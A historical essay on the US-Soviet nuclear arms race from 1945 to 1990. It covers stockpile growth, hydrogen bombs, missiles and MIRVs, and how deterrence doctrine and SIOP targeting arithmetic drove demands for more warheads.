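# The Nuclear Arms Race of 1945 to 1990: Escalation, Deterrence and Missed Chances for Restraint

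## From hand-built bombs to intercontinental missiles, 1945 to 1990

The nuclear arms race was the competition between the United States and the Soviet Union to build nuclear weapons and the aircraft, missiles and submarines to deliver them. It began in 1945, when the United States made the first atomic bombs and dropped two on Japan, and it wound down around 1990 as the Cold War ended. Britain, France, China and a few other states also built nuclear weapons in these years, but far fewer. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, calculate that the world had built about 125,000 nuclear warheads by 2013, and that the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) had made about 97 percent of them.

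A warhead is one nuclear explosive ready for delivery. A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or aircraft that sends it. Counts of the two can differ widely because one missile may carry ten warheads, and much of the confusion about who was ahead comes from mixing them up. Engineers express an explosion's yield, or force, as the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. A kiloton is a thousand tons, and a megaton is a million. *Proposed Declassification of the Yields of Retired Nuclear Weapons*, a US government fact sheet, lists official yields of 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb and 21 for the Nagasaki bomb.

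A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. A second strike is the victim's retaliation with whatever forces survive. A country that can still retaliate with devastating force after a first strike has a second-strike capability, and its rival has little to gain from attacking first. Neither term would have meant much in the 1940s, when there were very few nuclear weapons.

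### A handful of bombs, 1945 to 1947

For four years after Hiroshima the United States was the only nuclear power, and for the first two it had very few weapons. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists 2 weapons for 1945, 9 for 1946 and 13 for 1947. These were kits of parts, and early in 1947 the stock probably amounted to components for seven bombs, none fully assembled.

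The standard model was the Fat Man, the plutonium bomb of the type dropped on Nagasaki. It weighed between four and five tons, and a team of about forty specialists needed roughly two days to assemble one. Its batteries ran down within days, so an assembled bomb could not stay ready for long. The Army Air Forces also had few aircraft that could carry it, with 46 specially fitted B-29 bombers at the end of the war and only 23 of those still in working order by the end of 1946.

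After the war, the American bomb program was short of skilled people as well as plutonium. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a five-member civilian body, to take over the Manhattan Project from the Army, and it began work on January 1, 1947. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes the Los Alamos it inherited, the New Mexico laboratory that had designed the bomb, as "but a shell" of the wartime organization. Most of the laboratory's well-known scientists had left, and its temporary buildings were falling apart.

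Few people in government knew how small the stockpile was. In February 1947 the Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by the former Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer, asked for the figures. The Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, would release them only orally and only to within 20 percent. The advisers closed their notebooks while one of the commissioners recited the numbers. President Harry Truman learned the true state of the stockpile the same year. Someone in the room remembered that he "looked grim and gray," according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). The armed forces estimated that defeating the Soviet Union would take about four hundred bombs, and they lacked the teams to assemble even the few they had.

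### Factory goods, 1948 to 1960

In the spring of 1948 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission exploded three bombs at Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific in the Sandstone test series. The new designs produced more explosive force from less uranium and plutonium. Anders, Holl and colleagues (1983), in *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program*, write that the series enabled the Commission to double its small stockpile, and that in these years the Commission moved weapon production out of the laboratory and put it on "an assembly-line basis."

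The Atomic Energy Commission moved ordnance work from Los Alamos to Sandia, a laboratory at Albuquerque. According to Ullrich's *Tech Area II*, it built a group of buildings there in 1948 just for the final assembly of a weapon's non-nuclear parts. Within four years Sandia was handing most of that job to a network of specialized plants: one in Colorado that shaped plutonium, one in Kansas City that made electronic and plastic parts, and one near Amarillo, Texas, that assembled the finished weapon. The Mark 4 bomb, which entered the stockpile in 1949, was the first that engineers designed for series production and for handling by ordinary military crews.

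Each crisis abroad brought money for more plants. The Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 led the Atomic Energy Commission to add a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In May 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, decided they needed far more bombs than the existing plants could supply. The first Soviet atomic test followed that August, and war broke out in Korea in June 1950. In October 1950 Truman approved an expansion that cost $1.4 billion, as much as all the Manhattan Project's facilities. In January 1952 the National Security Council, the president's committee for foreign and defense policy, approved another expansion, which cost $4.9 billion. Anders and colleagues note that the Commission finished these plants ahead of schedule and then kept exceeding its own targets for uranium and plutonium.

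According to the Energy Department's 1945–1994 data, American plants built 43 weapons in 1948, 264 in 1950, 2,232 in 1957 and 7,178 in 1960. At the 1960 rate of nearly twenty a day, the United States made about as many warheads every two weeks or so as it had owned in total ten years earlier. By then, scarcity of material no longer limited production, and anyone who wanted fewer weapons had to argue for restraint.

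The US arsenal grew in variety as well as size. *Nuclear Weapons Databook* (Cochran, Arkin and colleagues, 1987) counts about 60,000 American warheads of 71 types built by 1986, for 116 kinds of weapon system. Many were not strategic, the planners' term for weapons meant for long-range use against the enemy's homeland. The armed services acquired nuclear depth bombs, nuclear air-defense missiles, a battlefield rocket called Honest John, and the Davy Crockett, which a few infantrymen could fire from a tripod. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimates in its *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* that more than half of the 1959 arsenal belonged to this shorter-range class.

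The Soviet Union also moved from laboratory work to factory production a few years later. Joseph Stalin had put his police chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of the bomb project, with the physicist Igor Kurchatov as its scientific head, and they tested their first weapon on August 29, 1949. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a list posted by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, estimates that the Soviet Union had 1 weapon in 1949, 5 in 1950, 50 in 1952 and 200 in 1955. By those estimates, the Soviet arsenal in 1955 was somewhat larger than the American arsenal had been in 1949.

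### The hydrogen bomb

The bombs of 1945 worked by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light atoms, and its yield has no practical limit. Truman ordered the Commission to develop one in January 1950, after a bitter debate among his advisers.

*What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* (Wellerstein, 2012) compares the American and Soviet tests, which came close together. In November 1952 the United States exploded a device called Mike in the Pacific. It yielded 10.4 megatons and destroyed the island of Elugelab, but it weighed more than 50 tons and was more an experiment than a weapon. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a 400-kiloton bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion. Existing Soviet bombers could carry it, but its designers could not have scaled it up to the megaton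 range. In March 1954 the American Bravo test reached 15 megatons with a device that could serve as the basis for a usable bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb, which was also deliverable, in November 1955.

The average yield of American nuclear weapons rose from about 62 kilotons in 1953 to about 1.2 megatons in 1955, and by 1957 it had passed 3 megatons. These averages come from dividing the Energy Department's total yield for the stockpile by the number of weapons. They give a better idea of the change hydrogen bombs brought than the thousandfold increase over fission bombs that writers often cite, including the Carnegie Endowment (2005). That ratio is right for the 15-megaton Bravo test and the 15-kiloton Hiroshima bomb, but few weapons in service were as large as Bravo. The Carnegie Endowment and others also date both countries' hydrogen bombs to 1953, which counts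 the Soviet test of that August. Most specialists would now class the device tested as something less than a true hydrogen bomb.

Total American yield peaked in 1960 at 20,491 megatons, equal to well over a million Hiroshima bombs. It then fell by nearly half within a year, while the number of warheads kept rising. The Air Force was retiring its largest bombs, and the missiles coming into service carried lighter warheads. Later, better guidance allowed a smaller explosion close to the target to do as much damage to it as a larger one farther away. By 1990 the total was 4,519 megatons. The Soviet Union had bigger missiles and kept to bigger warheads. The National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) notes that Soviet megatonnage stayed considerably higher than American in the latter part of the Cold War. Which arsenal was larger in 1975, for example, therefore depends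 on whether they are compared by number of warheads or by combined yield.

### From bombers to missiles

The B-29 could not fly from the United States to the Soviet Union and back, so for the first few years an atomic attack would have depended on air bases in Britain and other countries nearer the target. The B-36, which could make the round trip, began to arrive in 1948, but the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force branch responsible for long-range nuclear bombing, did not fully deploy it until 1951. At cruising speed a B-36 would have needed most of a day to reach Moscow. The jet-powered B-52, in service from 1955, cut the journey to about ten hours.

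Soviet bombers had a harder time reaching their targets. The Tu-4, a copy of the B-29, could reach most American cities only on a one-way flight, and the Soviet Union had no allies near the United States to lend it airfields. The Soviet Union introduced bombers with intercontinental range in the mid-1950s, but only in modest numbers. By 1957, a chain of radar stations across the Arctic would have given the United States and Canada a few hours' warning of an attack by these bombers.

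That chain was out of date the year it was completed. In August 1957 the Soviet Union flew an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, over its full range for the first time, and in October the same type of rocket put the satellite Sputnik into orbit. A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts, mostly through space, to its target. The trip from one country to the other took about half an hour, and neither side could stop a missile in flight. Nikita Khrushchev, who had emerged as Soviet leader after Stalin's death in 1953, boasted that his country was mass-producing rockets, and many Americans wrongly came to believe there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. The first American ICBM, Atlas, went on alert in 1959. The NRDC table lists six warheads on ICBMs that year and 7,000 for bombers.

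The early missiles were poor weapons for a second strike. They stood in the open or in light shelters, and their crews had to load liquid oxygen before launch, which took hours for the first Soviet model. An attacker who moved first could hope to destroy them on the ground. Two American systems of the early 1960s greatly reduced that weakness.

Minuteman, which went on alert in October 1962 during the Cuban missile crisis, burned solid fuel cast into the rocket at the factory, so it could sit for months in an underground concrete silo and launch within about a minute of the order. An enemy would have to hit each silo almost directly to destroy the missiles, and few missiles in the 1960s were accurate enough. Polaris, the first American submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM), went on patrol in November 1960, with sixteen missiles in each boat. A submarine that the enemy could not find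 was about as close as either country came to a guaranteed second strike.

President Dwight Eisenhower had started the American ICBM and submarine missile programs. John F. Kennedy and his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, enlarged them and then fixed their size. In 1967 the force reached 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles in 41 submarines, and it stayed at that level for years. The Soviet Union was far behind when Khrushchev backed down over Cuba in 1962. Leonid Brezhnev replaced him two years later, and under Brezhnev the Strategic Rocket Forces, the separate service that ran Soviet land-based missiles, put hundreds of new ICBMs into silos. Most of these still used liquid fuel, but crews could store it inside the missile. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States, and a modern class of missile submarine was joining its fleet.

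### Several warheads on one missile

In 1970 the United States deployed the first missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs, and the number of launchers became a poor guide to the number of warheads. The last stage of such a missile maneuvers in space and releases its warheads one after another, each on a course to its own target. The Minuteman III carried three warheads, and Poseidon, the successor to Polaris, usually carried about ten.

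The United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers both before and after it introduced MIRVs, but once 550 of them held Minuteman IIIs, the force carried 2,154 warheads. The increase at sea was larger, with 496 Poseidon missiles carrying close to 5,000 warheads. The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs from the mid-1970s, and its heaviest missile, which NATO called the SS-18, could deliver ten warheads from each of 308 silos. MIRVs also revived the fear of a first strike, since one missile could now threaten several of the enemy's.

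Missiles with multiple warheads came into service just as the United States and the Soviet Union were starting to limit launchers. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks ended in 1972 with a freeze on the number of missile launchers and a treaty that restricted defenses against missiles. Both sides kept adding warheads, which the terms allowed.

### From hours to minutes

The biggest change for the people who would have had to order a nuclear launch was that they had less time to decide. In 1950 an attack would have come by propeller aircraft, which radar could follow for hours. An ICBM would arrive half an hour after launch, and the large American warning radars in use from 1960 could detect it only for about the last fifteen minutes of its flight. Satellites that detected the heat of a launch added some warning time in the 1970s, but submarines reduced it again, since a missile fired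 from off the coast might land in about ten minutes. In the 1980s the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach targets in the western Soviet Union about as quickly.

Both militaries reacted by putting more of their forces on alert. By 1960 the Strategic Air Command kept a third of its bombers loaded with weapons and their crews close by, so that they could take off within fifteen minutes.

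Short warning times also helped settle an old dispute over who should hold the weapons. At first the civilian Commission kept physical custody of every bomb and would hand them over to the military only for use. When the Korean War began, Truman sent the non-nuclear parts of some bombs to bases in Britain, so only the cores would have to cross the Atlantic in an emergency. This was quick by the standards of 1950 but far too slow by 1960. Cochran and colleagues trace each step of the handover. After an order by Eisenhower in 1959, the Department of Defense held about 82 percent of the stockpile, and in February 1967 Lyndon Johnson gave it the rest.

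### How many weapons

The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967. The Soviet stockpile kept growing for almost twenty more years and overtook the American one in the second half of the 1970s.

| Year | United States: warheads (declassified) | United States: total yield in megatons (declassified) | Soviet Union: warheads (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1950 | 299 | 10 | 5 |
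| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1,605 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 15,153 | 6,129 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 9,695 | 11,643 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 7,368 | 19,055 |
| 1980 | 24,104 | 5,619 | 30,062 |
| 1985 | 23,368 | 5,217 | 39,197 |
| 1990 | 21,392 | 4,519 | 37,000 |

The American figures are official. In the 1990s, the Energy Department released the warhead totals up to 1961, along with the yields. The Pentagon fact sheet *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010) added the warhead totals from 1962 on, and the Energy Department's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) extends the series. The totals cover every warhead in the stockpile, including tactical weapons and inactive reserves, but not retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

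The Soviet figures are less certain. Kristensen and Norris point out that Moscow has released very little about the size of its stockpile, so outsiders have had to rely on official remarks and American assessments. Estimates of the American arsenal give a rough idea of the possible error, because the official count is known. The NRDC table lists 110 American weapons for 1948, when the declassified count is 50, and 3,057 for 1955, when it is 2,422. Some of the difference may come from what each compiler chose to count. Even so, an error of a quarter in the Soviet figures would not be surprising, and a number like 39,197 is less precise than it looks. The order of magnitude is reliable, as is the broad pattern of a long American lead, a steep Soviet climb from the 1960s, and a Soviet peak in the mid-1980s.

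Kristensen and Norris put the global peak at more than 70,000 warheads, in 1986. The two columns for 1985 add up to only about 62,600, and Britain, France and China together had little more than a thousand, too few to explain the difference. The higher figure probably includes retired warheads that were still intact.

By the time of that peak, the politics had begun to shift. The early 1980s had been tense, as both sides deployed new missiles in Europe and President Ronald Reagan expanded American forces. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, and in December 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of weapons, land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Large cuts in long-range forces came only after 1990. That year, the United States still had more than 21,000 warheads and the Soviet Union probably had about 37,000.

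### What historians dispute

Most historians agree on the outline of these events but have argued for decades about what drove them. Each government said it was responding to the other, and some scholars think this is largely true. Yet the American stockpile grew fastest between 1958 and 1960, when it was already about ten times the size of the Soviet one, and stopped growing in 1967, when the Soviet build-up was well under way. These scholars can attribute this timing to slow construction schedules and bad intelligence. Others emphasize the role of each country's armed services, weapons laboratories and the industries that depended on weapons contracts. Still others hold that the United States faced a hostile power and was right to arm as it did.

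In hindsight, it is easy to find moments when leaders might have stopped or slowed the arms race, such as the months before the first hydrogen bomb test and the years before MIRVs. To count one as a missed chance, a historian has to show that leaders could have taken it, that they could have checked whether the other side was complying, and that the other side would probably have accepted the bargain and kept it. The last condition is very hard to establish for the Soviet side, particularly while Stalin was alive.

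The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, and many people credit nuclear weapons. Even if they are right, it is unclear how many weapons were needed, since a few hundred warheads that could survive an attack might have deterred both governments as well as 60,000 did. The absence of war also does not prove that deterrence worked, because it may have nearly failed several times and the two countries may have been lucky.

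## How deterrence doctrine became a demand for more weapons

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it could gain. The idea seems to limit how many weapons a country needs, since a government that expects to lose its hundred largest cities is unlikely to be much more afraid of losing two hundred. Some American strategists saw this within a year of Hiroshima. But by 1961 the United States had a plan to use more than 3,000 nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, China and their allies, and the armed services were asking for much larger forces.

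### Averting war instead of winning it

Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale, set out the basic idea in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946). The chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, he wrote, but from then on it had to be to avert them. Brodie thought this changed the value of a lead in weapons. If 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy either country's economy, it would hardly matter that one side had 6,000 and the other 2,000.

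In the early 1950s the Eisenhower administration adopted massive retaliation, the threat to answer even a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. This was cheaper than matching the Soviet and Chinese armies in size, but the policy did not specify how much retaliation was enough. The Strategic Air Command based its figure on targets. Its planners listed what they wanted to destroy, worked out what that would take, and presented the total as a requirement. In June 1956 the command completed a study of the atomic weapons it would need in 1959. The National Security Archive (2015), a Washington research institute that published the study, calls it the most detailed list of nuclear targets ever declassified.

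The threat of massive retaliation became harder to believe once the Soviet Union could strike back with nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Illogic of Nuclear Escalation* says the policy then became a "suicide pact", because an American attack on Moscow over West Germany would bring a Soviet attack on New York. The Pentagon and Congress still routinely approved the Strategic Air Command's requests.

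### Surviving the first blow

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter argued that Westerners had become too comfortable with the idea of a nuclear stalemate. Wohlstetter was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, and his essay reached a wide readership when *Foreign Affairs* published it in January 1959. He criticized the journalist Richard Rovere for writing that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Rovere's claim assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter estimated that each bomber had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the enemy's attack, even if the bombers were kept at ten separate bases in shelters that could survive at the edge of a bomb crater.

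He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It had to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, have enough fuel to reach enemy territory, get past the air defenses, and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated. Because the losses compound, a hypothetical force that lost one in five of its remaining weapons at each of the last five hurdles would destroy targets with only about a third of its original weapons.

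Wohlstetter wanted the United States to protect its forces through a combination of shelter, dispersal, mobility and warning, rather than simply build more. He thought people who wanted to match Soviet numbers had misunderstood the problem, since one old atomic bomb could destroy a great many aircraft parked together. But his reasoning could also support a bigger force, because a commander who expects to lose four-fifths of his bombers can ask for five times as many. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1959 Air & Space Forces Magazine article on his argument, used it to call for deterrent strength that was "overwhelming — not marginal."

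Thomas Schelling, an economist who had also worked at RAND, asked why anyone would believe a threat to start a war that would ruin both sides. He answered in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a country could make such a threat believable by giving up some of its freedom to back down. The American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but if its soldiers had died, Washington would have found it very hard to stay out of the war. A government could also let a crisis grow until neither side fully controlled it. Neither method required more warheads than the enemy had. Schelling cared more about whether weapons could survive an attack, and in an essay on accidental war, Schelling (1960) favored those that could, because a government that had them would not need to act on every false alarm.

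### From "no cities" to assured destruction

A nuclear planner can target cities and factories, or target the enemy's weapons and bases, which strategists call counterforce. McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, at first wanted the ability to do both. His 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended forces that could strike back at Soviet bases while holding enough in reserve to destroy Soviet cities.

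He rejected "minimum deterrence", a force able to destroy only cities. He reasoned that if war began by accident, destroying the remaining Soviet weapons would save American lives. A city-only force would also do little to deter an attack on America's allies, since using it would invite the destruction of American cities. He also rejected a force large enough for a disarming first strike. The United States could not find missile submarines at sea, the Soviet Union could protect its missiles at relatively low cost, and the attempt might provoke an arms race.

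McNamara made part of this thinking public at the University of Michigan. In *No Cities*, McNamara (1962) said that the main aim in a nuclear war should be to destroy the enemy's forces, not its civilian population. If the United States spared Soviet cities at first but kept the means to destroy them, Soviet leaders would have a strong reason to spare American ones. The policy needed weapons for every Soviet base and a protected reserve. According to the introduction to a 2011 reprint, *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech*, the speech caused a furor because many people feared that talk of limited war would make nuclear war more likely, and McNamara soon played the idea down.

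McNamara turned to assured destruction, the ability to do unacceptable damage to an attacker after a surprise first strike. For the Soviet Union, the Pentagon defined unacceptable damage as the loss of 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry. The State Department's *Editorial Note*, which draws on a book by the former Pentagon analysts Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, describes this standard as a judgment by McNamara that the president and Congress accepted. Their office calculated that 100 delivered warheads of one megaton each would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Doubling the warheads to 200 would raise those figures only to 21 and 72 percent, because the first 100 would already have destroyed the largest cities.

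The standard probably owed more to those diminishing returns than to any knowledge of what Soviet leaders feared. Wohlstetter and Rowen had already asked, in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959), whether a threat to kill about 10 million Russians would be enough, which nobody could test. But assured destruction gave McNamara a number he could use to resist the Air Force. His staff wanted bombers, land-based missiles and submarines each to be able to deliver the equivalent of 400 megatons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*. William Kaufmann, one of his advisers, recalled the doctrine in 1996 as "a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily."

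### Four hundred weapons and 2,200

McNamara (1967) said in *Mutual Deterrence* that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons with an average yield of over a megaton. He said that 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. The United States therefore had more than five times as many weapons on alert as it needed to do this, without counting bombers that were not on alert.

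Some of the difference came from deliberate pessimism. McNamara said that planners had to assume the "worst plausible case", in which the Soviet Union struck first and effectively. His 1961 memorandum had projected that, after such an attack in 1967, about 36 percent of the alert weapons would reach their targets in the median case and about 15 percent in the pessimistic one. At those rates, roughly 800 or 340 of 2,200 weapons would reach their targets. The comparison is rough because the actual 1967 force differed from the one he had projected, but it means that a sufficiently cautious planner could justify a number close to 2,200 on the basis of assured destruction alone.

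An internal comment on the forces planned for 1969, published by the State Department, suggests how much this caution affected the number of missiles needed. Under expected conditions, the United States could destroy 57 percent of Soviet industry without any Minuteman missiles. Under pessimistic conditions, it needed 1,200 of them to destroy 51 percent. The writer asked, "How much 'assurance' of how much destruction is enough?" and thought the arguments for 1,200 missiles could justify 950 equally well.

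However, the military gave nearly every available weapon a target under the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the joint American plan for nuclear war. It never planned to fire 400 at cities and keep the rest as spares, so caution about Soviet attacks does not explain what the weapons were for.

### How planners filled the target list

The first version, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961. A joint staff at the Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha cut a catalog of more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations. Many were close enough together for one explosion to destroy several, which left 1,060 aim points, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a briefing for Kennedy. Burr (2007) reports in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* that the plan's official history counts 1,043, including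 706 in the Soviet Union.

The alert force had 1,685 weapons for these targets, and the full force, given at least 14 hours to prepare, had 3,267. Planners assigned weapons to each aim point until the probability that at least one would arrive reached the desired level. The Joint Chiefs had set a minimum of 75 percent. The Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) puts the average achieved at 85 percent.

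A margin of ten percentage points can be very expensive. As a hypothetical example, if each weapon has a 0.6 chance of arriving, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n weapons arrives is 1 − 0.4ⁿ.

| Weapons per aim point | Chance that at least one arrives | Weapons needed for 1,043 aim points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1,043 |
| 2 | 84% | 2,086 |
| 3 | 94% | 3,129 |
| 4 | 97% | 4,172 |

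Two weapons per aim point meet a standard of 75 percent but fall just short of 85 percent, which requires three. Raising the standard from 75 to 85 percent therefore increases the requirement from 2,086 weapons to 3,129 for the same targets. In practice the increase was less abrupt, because planners mixed weapons of different reliability and treated some targets as more important than others. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, complained that planners demanded 97 percent for 202 of the aim points, which in this example would take four weapons each.

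Planners also had to decide how sure they wanted to be of destroying a target. The rule called for a 90 percent chance of severe damage. In February 1961 Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, told McNamara that lowering the figure to 70 percent would cut the force in half and raising it to 99 percent would double it, according to a record of the meeting published by the National Security Archive. Both results follow from the way probabilities multiply, whatever chance of success each weapon has. If a certain number of weapons leaves a 10 percent chance of failure, the same number again leaves 10 percent of that, or 1 percent.

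The way planners measured damage further increased the number of weapons they called for. They counted only blast, not fire or radiation, and assumed that a weapon that missed did no damage. By their rules, destroying a city like Nagasaki took three 80-kiloton weapons, although a single bomb of about 20 kilotons had devastated Nagasaki itself. Critics called the result overkill, and Burke pointed out that the misses would also "kill a lot of Russians and Chinese."

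In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that a full US attack would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union, around half the population, and 104 million in China. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reproduces these figures and the Chiefs' estimate that even a US first strike would severely damage only 42 percent of the Soviet forces that could attack the United States. The plan far exceeded any standard of assured destruction, but it could not disarm the Soviet Union.

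### Eisenhower and the plan he approved

The historian David Rosenberg's "The Origins of Overkill" (1983) explains how deterrence doctrine became a demand for more weapons. It is based partly on Navy files that the government reclassified soon after he read them. In his account, the president wanted a smaller war plan, but the Strategic Air Command had enough independence to build a larger one. As intelligence agencies identified more Soviet targets, the Command asked for more weapons to hit them, and the other services were too weak to stop it.

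In November 1958 Eisenhower heard a briefing on a retaliatory attack that would put a weapon on every Soviet city with more than 25,000 people. He objected to "100 per cent pulverization" and asked which targets would paralyze the country most economically. A follow-up study compared attacks on military targets, on cities and industry, and on a mixture of the two. It concluded that only the mixture would let the United States "prevail". Eisenhower accepted the mixture in February 1960, along with the 75 percent minimum.

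That August he also agreed to let General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, direct the staff that would write the plan. Burke had argued for two hours that the Joint Chiefs would struggle to review a plan they had not drawn up themselves. One argument for giving Power the work was that his headquarters had computers, but a Navy inquiry later found that the Command used them for less than 5 percent of the targeting work.

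Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, went to Omaha in November 1960 and came back doubting that the damage rules made sense. Eisenhower told an aide that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", but he had only two months left in office. These details support Rosenberg's view that planning outran presidential control, although no general defied an order. Eisenhower approved each step himself, but he saw what he had approved only after the staff had turned his general guidance into a list of targets and weapons.

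Marine Corps commandant David Shoup asked Power whether the United States could leave China out of the attack if China was not in the war. Power reportedly said he hoped nobody would think of it, because it would "really screw up the plan." Admiral Roy Johnson, Power's deputy on the planning staff from 1961 to 1963, later said that overkill had raised the Command's prestige and "created the need for more forces, for a larger budget." Johnson was a Navy officer, and the Navy competed with the Air Force for money, but the arithmetic supports his claim.

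### Why counterforce has no natural stopping point

A list of target cities is short and changes slowly. McNamara's 1961 memorandum had 200 urban and industrial aim points for both 1965 and 1967. But his estimate of hardened Soviet ICBM sites, which only a very close hit could destroy, rose from between 200 and 500 for 1965 to between 400 and 1,100 for 1967. At an illustrative three weapons per target, each new Soviet silo would require three more American warheads.

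The memorandum compared McNamara's proposed forces with the larger ones that the Air Force and Navy wanted. He proposed having 1,887 long-range missiles by mid-1967, while the services proposed 3,569. The table gives his median estimates for that year, assuming a Soviet surprise attack.

| Median case, 1967 | McNamara's force | Services' force |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons on alert | 4,180 | 5,890 |
| Urban and industrial floor space destroyed | 79% | 79% |
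| Bomber bases destroyed | 94% | 99% |
| Unhardened ICBM sites destroyed | 82% | 97% |
| Hardened ICBM sites destroyed | 7% | 25% |

The forces the services requested would have cost about $10 billion more over five years and done no extra damage to Soviet cities. They would have destroyed more Soviet missiles, but still only one hardened site in four. McNamara concluded that the extra forces were not worth the money. A believer in counterforce could have concluded from that last figure that even the services had asked for too little. Whether an arsenal looks excessive or inadequate depends on its purpose, as Preble and Ruiz write in *In a Nuclear World, Arms Control Is the Only True Deterrent*.

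Assured destruction does limit how many weapons a country needs, but that limit can change. If the enemy makes its missiles more accurate or builds defenses against incoming warheads, the attacked country needs more weapons to deliver the same 400. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, which contained his proposals for the 1968 budget, recommended keeping the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles but putting multiple warheads on 400 of them and on the Navy's Poseidon.

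The war plan changed less than the speeches. Power had told the Joint Chiefs that he could draw up the next version under the old instructions, but under pressure from McNamara they gave him new ones. The resulting plan, SIOP-63, offered five main options, two of which avoided cities. It kept the requirement for a 90 percent chance of severe damage to nuclear sites and called for significant damage to 70 percent of the floor space in the hundred largest Soviet and Chinese cities. One insider later called the options "five choices for massive retaliation." The plan took effect in August 1962 and shaped its successors until the mid-1970s, long after McNamara had made assured destruction his public standard.

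### Limited options, 1974 to 1980

President Richard Nixon learned the details of the war plan within days of taking office in 1969. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, spent much of the next five years pressing the Pentagon for options for smaller attacks. Both men doubted that a president would order an all-out attack over a limited war in Europe, or that Soviet leaders would believe he might. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) traces Kissinger's campaign.

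In January 1974 Nixon signed a directive ordering plans for limited strikes, and James Schlesinger, his secretary of defense, defended it publicly. Under such a plan, the United States might hit a few military targets and then pause, leaving the Soviet Union with much to lose if it continued. Schelling had made much the same point about bargaining. President Jimmy Carter's directive of July 1980 kept the limited options and put more emphasis on targeting Soviet military forces and leaders. Usable limited plans did not reach the president until the late 1970s and early 1980s.

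A limited strike uses few weapons, so the new doctrine could have supported a smaller arsenal. But Nixon and Carter wanted limited options in addition to the large ones, and the old targets stayed on the list. Both also wanted a reserve that could survive weeks of fighting, and some of the limited options required more accurate missiles.

### Soviet doctrine

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union had few missiles, and they were exposed, so its planners had good reason to doubt that they could retaliate after an American attack. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents a 1995 study by the Pentagon contractor BDM, based largely on interviews with former Soviet officers and weapons officials. According to the study, Defense Minister Andrei Grechko and other military leaders in the 1960s wanted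 to be able to preempt, meaning to strike once they saw the United States preparing to attack. They distinguished this from starting a nuclear war unprovoked, which the interviewees said was never Soviet doctrine. American plans also included a preemptive option.

Preemption never became official policy. Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin opposed it so firmly that he forbade people to discuss it. In 1968 a Defense Ministry study found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. Soviet leaders then paid for harder silos, better warning systems and more reliable communications so that their forces could retaliate. They also put more emphasis on launch on warning, firing missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Preemption remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980.

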